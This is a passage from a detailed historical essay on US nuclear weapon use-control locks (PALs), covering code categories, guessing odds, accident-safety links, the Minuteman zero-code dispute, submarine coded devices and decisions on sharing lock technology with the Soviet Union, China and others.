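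On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Agnew said he had given the sentry in Germany much the same advice. The order might well have worked, but only if it reached the right people, and they recognized an unauthorized launch in time and were willing to destroy their own side's missiles during a Soviet attack.

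With a lock, the warheads would have stayed unusable without the code, so the Americans at the sites would not have had to act so quickly. Even this advantage would have depended on keeping the code away from the launch sites, and Wiesner's memo allowed custodians to hold it there. The arrangement was never tested on the Jupiters, because the United States withdrew them from Turkey in the spring of 1963, before the date by which Wiesner had expected them to have locks.

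## How the locks work and how they improved, 1961–2004

The switch inside the first permissive action links came out of research on accidents. In the late 1950s Sandia was fitting warheads with environmental sensors, but a sensor that detects the motions of flight is no use on a demolition charge, which soldiers carry to a bridge or tunnel and leave there. According to Stevens, a Sandia engineer named Donald Wilkes had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used instead. It closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Two of Wilkes's colleagues briefed Harold Agnew on such components in 1960, and Agnew drew on the switch when he proposed a lock early in 1961.

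Stevens describes the pulses as a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". A fire or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce the right pattern, but a person might find it out fairly easily. Once the switch became a lock, its designers had to worry about people guessing the code, learning it, or bypassing it by working on the hardware behind the switch, and a longer code helps only against guessing.

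### From combination locks to category F

The main types of American lock, with the weakness that each one addressed, are:

| Lock | Code length | What it added | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three to five digits, depending on the model | A tumbler lock that blocked the arming parts or access to them | Reliance on guards and removable parts |
| Category A | Four digits | An electromechanical switch in a missile warhead, which crews opened with a portable controller | Locks that an intruder could reach easily |
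| Category B | Four digits | Unlocking from the cockpit, checking and changing the code, relocking; a limit on tries in later models | The need to unlock a bomb before takeoff; repeated guessing |
| Category C | Six digits | A longer code with a limit on tries | Short codes |
| Category D | Six digits, with several valid codes | Separate codes for different groups of weapons, training codes, disablement | A single code for every purpose; tampering |
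| Category F | Twelve digits | A much longer code, with features similar to category D | The remaining risk from guessing or a partly known code |

Accounts differ on some details. Elliott says that categories B and C both used codes of up to six digits, and category C may have been only a later model of category B. He also dates the major improvements to the 1980s, but engineers first designed category D for the Lance, a battlefield missile of the 1970s. Public lists of the categories omit E.

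By about 2005 every bomb and cruise missile in Elliott's table of the American stockpile had a category D or F lock. The bombs for long-range bombers had category D. The B61-3, B61-4 and B61-10, which are bombs for fighter aircraft, had category F, whose twelve-digit code was the longest. They included the types that the United States kept at allied bases in Europe, and weapons of that kind had prompted the lock program. Elliott lists the locks on ballistic missile warheads as unknown.

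### Guessing a code

A guesser who can try k different codes on a lock with a d-digit code succeeds with probability k/10^d. There are 10^d possible codes, and if someone chose the code at random, each is equally likely to be right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lock shuts down after five wrong entries:

| Digits | Possible codes | Chance with five guesses | Chance if the guesser already knows half the digits |
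|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200,000 |

The last column matters because two people typically share the code, each knowing only part of it. Someone who knows half of a four-digit code has only two digits left to guess and a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding, which is too high for a nuclear weapon. This may be a better argument for twelve digits than the risk from an outsider, whose chances are already small with six digits.

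Anyone with enough time can guess the code to a lock that allows unlimited tries. At ten seconds a try, testing every four-digit code would take about 28 hours, every six-digit code about four months, and every twelve-digit code more than 300,000 years. Elliott says that category A locks allowed unlimited tries, on the assumption that the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands. A rogue officer could hardly work through thousands of combinations at a guarded base, but a thief could do so after taking the weapon away.

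The figures in the table also depend on the code being secret and random. If it isn't random, a guesser should try the most likely codes first, and his chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the codes he tries. For example, if custodians always used calendar dates as four-digit codes, there would be only 366 possibilities, and five guesses would succeed about 1.4 percent of the time, 27 times as often as against a random code. If one weapon in a hundred still had a factory setting that the guesser knew, he would have at least a one percent chance against a randomly chosen weapon, however many digits its code had. He would succeed on the first guess against a code that everyone knows, such as the row of zeros reportedly used on Minuteman missiles.

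Some category D locks accepted any of six codes, so that commanders could unlock one group of weapons and leave others locked. Accepting six codes instead of one raised the chance that five random guesses would open a lock from one in 200,000 to about one in 33,000. That small added risk seems reasonable, because the separate codes let commanders avoid releasing one that opened everything.

A limit on tries makes it more likely that a crew with a valid order will fail to unlock the weapon. If a crew mistypes one entry in twenty, and its errors are independent, it will use up five tries about three times in ten million. That figure is almost no use for estimating the risk when a crew has received the wrong code or copied it down wrongly, because the crew will keep entering the same wrong digits until it runs out of tries.

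### Getting past the switch

Designers protected the early switches mainly by burying them inside the weapon, so that an intruder had to take it partly apart and then reassemble it in working order. As Wiesner had recognized, this would not stop a government with a captured warhead for long.

In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission moved Livermore's work on a stronger system to Sandia. The aim was to combine the lock with a protective system that would disable the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. Stevens defines this kind of disablement as making one or more parts inoperable "for a time delay against a specific threat". It may therefore be temporary, and it may not work against a threat the designers did not consider.

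Sandia's engineers had finished their advanced development work by about 1965, but no new weapon was ready to use the technology, so they put it aside until one was. The laboratories could show that a device worked, but the armed services still had to ask for a weapon that included it. This helps explain why the more protective locks arrived years after Kennedy ordered research on them.

The later locks were buried inside the weapon and had a protective covering. According to Elliott, if someone pierces the covering to tamper with the electronics, the lock may disable or destroy the weapon. He says that category D and F locks can disable a warhead either by locking it or by violent means, and that the lock on the B83 bomb can destroy vital components. Officials have not published how any of this works.

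A bomb that has permanently disabled itself must go back to a weapons plant for repair. That is acceptable if a thief has it, but if a custodian damages it by mistake or a saboteur sets off the protection, the United States loses a weapon it might need. Disablement therefore strengthens the "never" side of the always/never requirement but somewhat weakens the "always" side.

### Keeping the codes useful

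Donald Cotter and Leon Smith of Sandia went to Europe to help American officers devise a system for managing and releasing the codes for the early locks. Other engineers followed to deal with unreliable batteries and battery chargers. A crew with a genuine order and the right code could still fail to unlock the weapon if the controller had no power.

Codes also need to be replaced, because people who know them change jobs, an exercise may expose one by accident, and a crisis may lead commanders to send codes to units that end up not needing them. From category B onward, crews could put a new code into the lock and confirm that it worked. The old code still works on any weapon that crews have not yet reached, and every change creates another chance for the code in the weapon to differ from the one in the headquarters safe.

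Between 1995 and 2004 the United States developed and fielded a new code management system for weapons with coded locks. Its software and equipment helped specialists lock, unlock and recode the weapons with less manual handling of codes. The improvement was mostly in logistics, which determine whether a twelve-digit code stays secret and reaches the right crew. The system also made the lock's guarantee depend on the security of the computers that produced and carried the codes.

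### Why accident protection is separate

A lock and an accident-safety switch can look very similar on a wiring diagram, because both interrupt the arming circuits until something closes them. Stevens explains that they should close at different times. A safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target. A lock should close soon after a proper order arrives, so that the crew is ready to carry it out. One switch can't do both, and Sandia kept the two kinds of device physically separate and assigned them to different engineering groups.

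Modern protection against accidents uses strong links and weak links. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, describes the arrangement. Sandia developed it in 1972, and it entered the stockpile in 1977 with the B61-5 bomb. Barriers enclose the electrical parts needed for detonation and keep stray energy away from them. Arming and firing power can enter only through strong links, switches tough enough to stay open in a fire or crash.

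One strong link closes when it receives a signal showing that a person intends to arm the weapon. The other responds to the weapon's motion, as the older environmental sensors did. The weak link is a part the weapon needs to detonate, such as a capacitor, and it fails in less severe conditions than the strong links. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong links do. The weapon can then no longer detonate, even if the strong links melt.

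The signal for a strong link is usually a sequence of 24 events, according to Elliott, and one wrong sequence locks the mechanism. If each event can take two forms, there are about 17 million possible sequences. Damaged wiring should not produce the correct one. It is more likely to produce a steady or repeating signal than a random one, so designers choose irregular sequences. The sequence does not have to be secret, because secrecy does not protect against accidents such as fires, whereas a PAL code has to be hard for a person to discover.

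Some B61-5 bombs stood on alert in Europe beneath F-4 aircraft, which had no equipment for sending the strong-link signal in flight. The Air Force could have had the loading crew send it on the ground, but chose to set a switch that bypassed the link, leaving the bombs without one of their two main protections. Stevens objected, and argued that the crew should send the signal when it entered the PAL code, which he understood to happen as late as practicable.

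### One in a thousand, twice

Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the modern numerical limits for accidental detonation in 1968. The older requirements allowed a one-in-a-million chance of premature detonation but did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. As Stevens recounts, if the figure applied to each weapon and the country had about 10,000 of them, the expected number of accidental detonations was 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 0.01, which no politician could have defended.

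Walske set the two limits on the probability of an unintended nuclear detonation that are still in force. For normal conditions, he set the limit at one in a billion per weapon, which brought the figure for the whole stockpile down to about one in 100,000. For accidents, he kept the limit at one in a million. When he sent out the standards, he wrote that he did not expect them to add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

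Engineers can't crash enough bombs to verify a one-in-a-million chance of accidental detonation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing one in a million takes about three million. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported a way to support the figure without that many trials. Tests and analysis gave confidence that, in many kinds of accidents, a single strong link would fail less than once in a thousand times. If a weapon has two independent links, and an accidental detonation requires both to fail, the probability is at most 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

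Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the links fail independently. In general, the probability that both fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. An accident severe enough to defeat one link is likely to be worse than average for the other. If the second link fails in one out of ten accidents that defeat the first, the combined probability is one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

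A rare shared cause can invalidate the calculation. Suppose that one accident in 100,000 produces a crushing force that defeats both links, and that their other failures are independent. Each link can still meet its limit of one failure in a thousand, but the chance that both fail is now about eleven in a million, nearly all of it from the shared cause. To meet the requirement, engineers have to show that shared causes occur in fewer than one accident in a million, which is about as hard as the original problem.

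To address this, the designers built the two strong links differently, and Elliott says that "presumably" whatever defeats one will not also defeat the other. They also relied on the weak link to protect against extreme heat and crushing, the conditions most likely to make both strong links fail together. To do this reliably, the weak link has to be exposed to the same conditions as the strong links, so the designers put them all in the same region of the weapon. This placement also exposes both strong links to the same accident, so the defense depends on the weak link failing first every time.

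These are good reasons to believe that two links are much safer than one, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of one in a million. Such a figure can also depend on operating rules. By the panel's reasoning, a B61-5 with one link bypassed had one-in-a-thousand protection, even though its design met the one-in-a-million requirement.

### What better models showed in 1990

The Drell panel found a more basic problem in the calculations of how a nuclear detonation might begin. These had long used two-dimensional models because computers could not handle more. Over the previous three years, much faster supercomputers had made realistic three-dimensional calculations possible. The new calculations showed that the older models were inadequate and in some cases "misleading" about how an accident might scatter radioactive material or cause a nuclear explosion. For some warheads in the stockpile,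 the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

The strong links' one-in-a-million figure covers detonation through the electrical system. But a crash or fire can also set off a weapon's conventional explosive directly, without closing any switch, and that might cause a nuclear explosion. Under a separate 1968 requirement, if the explosive went off at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT could be no more than one in a million. The finding concerned this second risk, because the two-dimensional models had been part of the evidence on how warheads would behave in such an accident. A weapon could therefore be more dangerous than its designers thought even if every strong link worked perfectly.

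Earlier safety estimates for this kind of accident had also multiplied probabilities. Stevens reports that one estimate multiplied a one-in-a-thousand chance that the explosive would go off at a particular point by a one-in-a-thousand chance that a detonation there would produce a nuclear yield. He thought such methods were fundamentally weak because they do not properly account for how errors in the separate figures combine. If both figures are too low by a factor of ten, the product is too low by a factor of a hundred. The 1968 requirement removed this particular difficulty by applying to whichever detonation point was worst.

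No one could have found the error in the models from the accident record. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a parallel assessment for Congress, Kidder called the nuclear safety record over 45 years "perfect", and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear yield. But there had been only dozens of accidents. If there were fifty, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a 95 percent chance that none of them did. The record is therefore consistent with a risk a thousand times higher than the requirement allows.

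The panel therefore wanted those in charge to prove that a weapon was safe, not to settle for a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. It said there was "nothing magic" about one in a million, and that confidence in having met the figure mattered more than the figure itself. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of the panel's findings, says that for some weapons the data needed for a credible safety analysis did not exist. The reliability of a guarantee based on a calculation depends on the model used, and in these cases officials had either a misleading model or too little data to use one.

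Many weapons also lacked the hardware. Only 52 percent of the stockpile was due to have the modern system of strong and weak links at the start of 1990, eighteen years after Sandia developed it. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a published extract from the panel's report, noted that the government had only recently taken one missile, the SRAM-A, off alert bombers. Officials had been hearing concerns about its safety since 1974. The retirement of older weapons had done much to resolve the panel's concerns by the mid-1990s, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns on nuclear weapons.

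### How well the locks resist a bypass

By the late 1980s some specialists believed that a thief could not detonate a weapon with one of the newest locks even if he had its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Elliott similarly writes that locks and strong links together make use without the codes and signals "effectively impossible". This may well be true, but the evidence is classified tests and the judgment of people who have seen them, and no one has published a proof.

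Some of the early testing is now public in outline. When Sandia began work on the advanced locks, it still had no performance specification to test them against. Stevens says the laboratory set up a group of "blackhats" to play the attacker, while the designers were called "whitehats". Sandia also hired two outside organizations, including the Stanford Research Institute, to attack the leading designs between 1963 and 1965.

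Such tests are hard to interpret. Sandia sent a prototype of the first coded switch to a National Security Agency facility, where specialists spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied and later worked out how to find it. If the testing had stopped with the agency, the switch would have looked stronger than it was. Stevens concludes that an attacker's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designers.

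A failed attack on a lock is good evidence that it would resist attackers with the same skills, tools and time, and weaker evidence that it would resist anyone else. Decades of failed attacks by experts who knew the designs would be strong evidence. The public can't tell how close the actual record comes to this, because it doesn't know who attacked the later locks, how long they had or what they found. The secrecy is justified, since a full test report could help a thief, but it means outsiders have to take the locks' security largely on trust.

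The tests that Stevens describes also covered only the protective hardware, not code management or other administrative procedures, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the codes were safe. One of the Energy Department's research goals is still a weapon that nobody could misuse without remanufacturing it, which suggests that the department does not think every weapon in the stockpile meets that standard.

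## Missing locks and known codes, 1962–1997

In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs installed on every American nuclear weapon in NATO commands. His science adviser expected the work to take until August 1964, but in 1974 many of the weapons still had no PAL. The secretary of defense discovered this during a conflict between two countries that hosted some of the weapons.

### Two allies in conflict, 1974

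On July 15, 1974, Greek officers in the Cypriot National Guard overthrew the president of Cyprus on orders from the military junta in Athens. Turkey soon invaded the island. According to *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Turkey ended up controlling nearly 40 percent of Cyprus, the junta collapsed, and Greece withdrew its military from NATO.

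Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, described a 1974 conflict between two NATO members in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004). He recalled that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger learned during the conflict that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed did not name the countries, but he almost certainly meant Greece and Turkey.

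Representative Holifield's committee had feared something like this since its tour of the bases in 1960. The Greek junta had come to power in a coup in 1967, and one of its officers had overthrown its leader in 1973. To use a weapon that had no PAL, a commander would only have had to overcome the American guards and replace any parts they kept separately.

Reed published his account thirty years after the crisis, and a memoir is weak evidence for how many locks were missing. Records from the year after the crisis do support his claim that officials were worried. In mid-1975 Congress stopped military aid to Turkey, and the Turks began closing American bases. The National Security Archive describes a White House meeting where General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Gerald Ford and Schlesinger that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly". PALs were meant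 to make the safety of the weapons depend less on the host country's behavior.

### What counted as a lock

Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981. Their figure conflicts with other accounts that the United States finished installing PALs in 1976, two years after Schlesinger's discovery.

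Both claims can be true if the first one counts a mechanical combination lock as a PAL. Every weapon may have had some kind of lock by 1976, while half had only the mechanical type that Jerome Wiesner proposed as a stopgap in 1962. No public inventory exists to confirm this, but it is the simplest way to reconcile the two claims.

The weapons with mechanical locks included artillery shells, demolition charges, and the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles. Troops would have taken several of these close to the front, where General Norstad had most feared unauthorized use. The locks were meant to stop people from using a weapon as its designers intended. They could stop a gun crew from firing a shell, but were much less useful against someone who took the shell to a workshop.

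The figure for 1981 is worse than it looks, because a thief can often choose which weapon to steal. If half the weapons have strong locks and half have weak ones, he'll look for a weak one, and the strong locks won't delay him. A pilot who wants to misuse the bomb already under his aircraft has no such choice, so each new lock does help against him.

The weaker locks disappeared slowly. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), the joint report to the president for 1988 by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, describes plans to upgrade older B61 bombs so that those suitable for overseas deployment would have category D locks. In their report for 1989, the departments recorded the retirement of the Nike Hercules warheads and a small demolition charge, both of which had relied on mechanical locks. One was obsolete and the other was no longer needed. The departments also warned that tight budgets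 would determine how quickly improvements in safety and control reached the stockpile.

### Eight zeros

The best-known dispute about a nuclear code concerns the Minuteman, a long-range missile that the United States first deployed in silos in 1962. Its lock was a coded panel in the underground launch center, one of the launch controls that people loosely call PALs.

Bruce Blair, who co-wrote *Right of Launch*, had been a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) recounts asking McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, about the locks in January 2004. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and regarded them as essential. Blair told him that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination, 00000000. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

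Blair blamed Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. He thought the command worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might obstruct a wartime order.

The Air Force denied the story in a document for Congress that became public in 2014. Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, quotes the Air Force's claim that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman. The Air Force explained that crews must first enable the missile and two launch centers must then command it to launch, using codes that the centers do not store.

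Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The June 1973 edition shows the panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero, where crews were to leave them "under normal conditions". This alone proves little about the code, because the thumbwheels could be left at zero even if the code was some other number.

The launch checklist in the same manual is better evidence. It has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. So if the wheels were at zero before the order came, they were still at zero when the crew unlocked the missiles. Blair also remembered a checklist that required crews to confirm nobody had accidentally dialed in a digit other than zero.

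By March 1978, crews instead normally left the wheels at "P7", repeated six times, and a new step, 16A, required them to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. According to Blair, no earlier manual in the series, which went back to 1962, had mentioned unlock codes.

Strategic Air Command's own historians explained the change in their history of 1977. The command had needed to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center. It would then install a new panel that worked only with an unlock code sent to crews in the message authorizing a launch. The code must have been in the launch centers for the command to remove it, so this passage is the strongest evidence for Blair's main claim.

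The Air Force's denial may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the enable command to the missiles. Perhaps the equipment stored that code, and eight zeros was the setting that released it. The Air Force could then say that no code of eight zeros had ever enabled a missile. But the crew would still have needed nothing from outside the launch center, which was the weakness Blair complained about.

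The Air Force's reply also implied that crews had needed a code from higher authority during the 1970s. This was true in the last few years of the decade, but the manuals and the command's history contradict it for the years before 1977, so Blair was right to call the reply misleading.

The evidence for some of Blair's other claims is weaker. The manuals show how crews set the panel but not why, so the evidence for the command's motive is largely his word. In a letter that appeared in Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear Misileer* (2008), he also wrote that the command had circumvented the codes without telling the Pentagon or the White House. McNamara's surprise supports this, but only Blair reported it, and McNamara was recalling events from about forty years earlier. The 1973 manual was also unclassified, which makes it less likely that the command was keeping the practice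 secret.

Without an outside code, protection against a rogue crew depended on other officers. Normally, crews in two launch centers had to vote to launch. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes an exception meant for a war in which only one center survived. A single crew's vote would launch all fifty of the squadron's missiles after a delay of at least thirty minutes, unless one of the other four crews vetoed it. Before 1977, two conspirators could therefore have launched all fifty if nobody else in the squadron had reacted in that time.

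### Rivet Save

Rivet Save, the program that removed the code, was meant mainly to save money. According to the National Park Service, missile crews had been working tours of 36 or 40 hours, alternating blocks of eight or twelve hours underground with rest in a building on the surface. One former officer recalled that crews were not supposed to sleep while underground.

Strategic Air Command wanted fewer Minuteman crews, and Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts the reduction at a third of all Minuteman crew members. From July 1977 a crew stayed underground for a single 24-hour shift, and one officer could sleep while the other kept watch.

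This conflicted with the two-person rule. One officer being asleep would not by itself have let the other launch the missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers*, the launch keys were in a box that opened only with both officers' combinations, and the keyholes were twelve feet apart. But these measures depended on both officers being awake to protect their combinations and notice what the other was doing. The command's historians wrote that Rivet Save required new equipment to prevent an unauthorized launch "while one crewmember slept".

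A technical barrier replaced part of a human one. This was probably a good exchange for preventing unauthorized launches, because even two officers who conspired could not launch without the code. The human barrier was also weaker than the rules suggested. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty for years and that the Air Force had ignored it.

But the code could not do everything the second officer could have done, such as notice a mistake, respond to an intruder, or help decide whether to veto another crew's launch. Blair objected that the officer on watch sometimes fell asleep too, and that crews pulled the circuit breakers on their alarms to rest better. This weakened the protection against a single-vote launch, which depended on other crews being alert, although the lock made such a launch much harder to start.

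The new arrangement needed its own rules, and crews sometimes broke them. The Air Force required both officers to be awake whenever the launch center's blast door was open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that twice in one year, at bases in North Dakota and Montana, officers deliberately left the door open while one of them slept. The Air Force punished both crews.

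Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since he left the service in 1974, mainly to protect the missiles against terrorists. His campaign may have helped, but the command's historians attributed the new panels to the reduction in crews. For the Minuteman's first fifteen years in service, the command kept a code that its crews already had, despite the danger of an unauthorized launch.

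Since then, launch crews have depended on other organizations for the code. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command provide the codes to enable and launch the missiles. *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that crews change the launch codes every year.

The Los Angeles Times reported that only the president or his successors had the enabling code, but Blair wrote that military commanders hold all the codes for authenticating orders and unlocking missiles. He added that the codes are widely dispersed so that an attack on a few headquarters could not prevent retaliation. On his account, the code restrains the two officers in a launch bunker, who don't have it, but not a senior commander who has it and can send a convincing order.

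### Bombs unlocked before takeoff

Bombs for strategic bombers had PALs, but these protected the bombs mainly in storage. Blair explains that crews "zeroed out" the PALs when they loaded the bombs onto an aircraft on alert. They then relied on a coded cockpit switch that controlled the bomb bay.

A bomber on alert had to take off within minutes of a warning, but the order to attack might arrive hours later, when the aircraft was far from anyone with a portable controller. Some aircraft had a cockpit switch that let the crew unlock the bombs, but only after an authorization code arrived. The B-1 lacked this switch, apparently to save money, so its crew had to unlock the bombs on the ground.

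This protected reasonably well against a disloyal crew in flight, but the lock was now on the aircraft instead of the bomb. A thief who took a bomb from a bomber parked on alert, or from the wreckage of one, would find its PAL already open. Only the safety devices, designed for accidents, would still be in his way. Blair notes that officials rated every PAL and coded switch by how long it would take to bypass, and that time could be quite different for the same bomb in a bunker and on a runway.

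By 1994 American bombers were no longer on day-to-day alert, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994). Their bombs could therefore stay in storage with the locks closed. This removed the peacetime problem without new hardware, although the problem would return if a crisis put loaded bombers back on alert.

### Submarines

The Navy's missile submarines had no coded locks on their missiles at sea during the Cold War. No foreign troops had custody of the weapons, and an enemy could hardly seize one from a submerged submarine. Messages to submarines also traveled slowly and might not arrive at all after an attack, so a crew with locked missiles might have known that it should fire but lacked the code. The Navy was especially reluctant to risk this because submarines were the part of the force most likely to survive a first strike.

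The Navy relied on several keys, announcements over the public address system, and the participation of most of the crew to prevent an unauthorized launch. These procedures would probably have stopped a captain who acted alone. They would have been weaker if he had persuaded the crew that an order was genuine, because everyone and everything needed for a launch was on board.

Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney set up an outside committee, chaired by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, to review the problem. According to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the committee considered coded electronic locks for all nuclear weapons at sea, as well as devices that could destroy a missile after a mistaken launch. In September 1994 the Defense Department's review of nuclear policy recommended coded control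 devices on every nuclear weapon system, including submarines, by 1997. NTI finds "compelling evidence" that the department carried this out for the missile submarines, and secondary sources date its completion to 1996 or 1997. Little public information exists about what happened to the proposal for destroying missiles in flight.

The submarine device probably counts as a PAL under the Pentagon handbook's broad definition, which covers launching as well as arming. It is not a PAL in the narrower sense of a lock that keeps the warhead from arming, and it would not protect a warhead removed from the missile. Officials called it a "coded control device", a wider category that includes PALs. So by about 1997 every American nuclear weapon system was supposed to have some coded control, but we can't conclude that every weapon ready for use had a closed PAL.

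Requiring a code from outside the submarine also helps protect against false launch orders. Blair describes a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s that found hackers could have remotely taken over the main transmitter of the naval radio network used to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order. If the message must also contain the unlock code, a hacker needs that code as well as control of the transmitter.

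### Who could check

A lock provides a real guarantee only if it is on the weapon, its code is secret from the people it is meant to restrain, and someone outside the organization that operates the weapon can check both. Many tactical weapons had no lock in 1974, and the people the Minuteman's lock was meant to restrain knew its code until 1977. In each case, a secretary of defense had apparently believed that the locks were in place and working.

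Outside checks matter because the operating organization has its own reasons to prefer a weaker lock. Strategic Air Command's main job was to ensure its missiles would fire when ordered, and a code known to every crew made that more certain. Loyal officers could still have given less weight than McNamara did to preventing an unauthorized launch.

The check also has to include inspecting the equipment and procedures. McNamara knew that the locks existed, and many launch officers knew how they were set. An observer sent to watch a crew go through its checklist would probably have discovered the problem in an afternoon. When Congress asked about the zeros decades later, the Air Force provided the answer, even though its own conduct was in question.

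Crews also do not always follow official procedures. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. The incidents included equipment failures, security lapses and some intentional violations of the safety rules, though most may not have been dangerous.

The Department of Energy has sometimes provided an effective outside check, though the clearest example concerns accidents. In 1989 it decided that it could no longer verify that certain older weapons met the Defense Department's safety standards, because they lacked modern protection against fires and crashes. The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, then endorsed a procedure that required the armed services to review every system that used these weapons. If a system could not meet the standards, both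 departments had to assess the risk of keeping it. The Energy Department had the technical knowledge to judge the weapons and a formal role that let it withhold approval.

Use control was harder to check this way. The departments' report for 1989 said the Pentagon still needed an overarching policy with standards for issues common to all the services. Without common standards, an inspector could tell whether a weapon had a lock but would have had trouble judging whether the lock was good enough.

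The Kirkpatrick committee was one way to reconcile outside checks with the need for secrecy. It worked with classified information, heard from experts outside government, used teams that tried to find weaknesses, and considered dissenting views. The government has released the committee's final report only with large parts removed. The government had announced the submarine devices in advance, but NTI still had to piece together evidence of their installation from policy documents and secondary sources.

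## Locks in other nuclear states, 1961–2026

An unauthorized Soviet missile launch could have killed as many Americans as an authorized one, so the United States had a selfish reason to help the Soviet Union, its main enemy, control Soviet weapons. It did so in the early 1960s, but three decades later it would not give China or Pakistan the same help.

Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, tries to explain why. He used archives and interviews to compare four decisions about American technology for nuclear safety and security, a category that includes PALs:

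| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the permissive link at a public arms control conference in Michigan. The most useful thing to know about a PAL at the time was that a weapon could be made to require a code held elsewhere, and an official could explain that in a speech. Soviet engineers could design their own switch from that idea, without either side showing the other a warhead.

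The tamper-resistant American locks of the 1990s were much harder to share. To help another country build one, an engineer would have to discuss how that country's warhead is wired and how an intruder might cut into it. Much of what he knows is tacit: he learned it by building devices and watching colleagues break them, and he could not write it all down. He also has to judge what he can say without giving away American designs, and whether the other side's questions are honest. Ding argues that this takes trust, which engineers build through repeated contact. A president could want to share a complex lock and find that nobody was in a position to do it. (RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson about early contact between experts for AI.)

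There are simpler explanations than Ding's. Washington may refuse to share locks because the recipient would learn from them how to build better weapons, or because politicians would lose too much support at home by helping an unpopular country. The Chinese case is a good test of these explanations against Ding's.

### China's request

The most detailed account by a participant is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997. In 1982 Harold Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, where his hosts asked for help with PALs. Agnew took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials replied that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought their response was very shortsighted.

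The legal argument looks weak in China's case. The treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire them. The ban on help does not cover China, which tested in 1964, because the treaty counts any country that tested before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state. A lock is also not a weapon. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle. The treaty was a better reason for refusing Pakistan, which is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it first tested in 1998.

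Chinese and American weapon scientists had a fair amount of contact, more than we should expect if Ding is right. A Chinese group that included Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, came to Los Alamos in 1988. Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapon sites in 1990, and Hecker led a delegation to the main Chinese weapons laboratory in October 1994. His hosts said they were particularly interested in collaborating on the safety and security of weapons. The Americans had concluded that Chinese designers put reliability first and left safety largely to procedures.

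The US government then confined the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and most worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories lost the close ties they had built with China's weapon scientists. In 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped.

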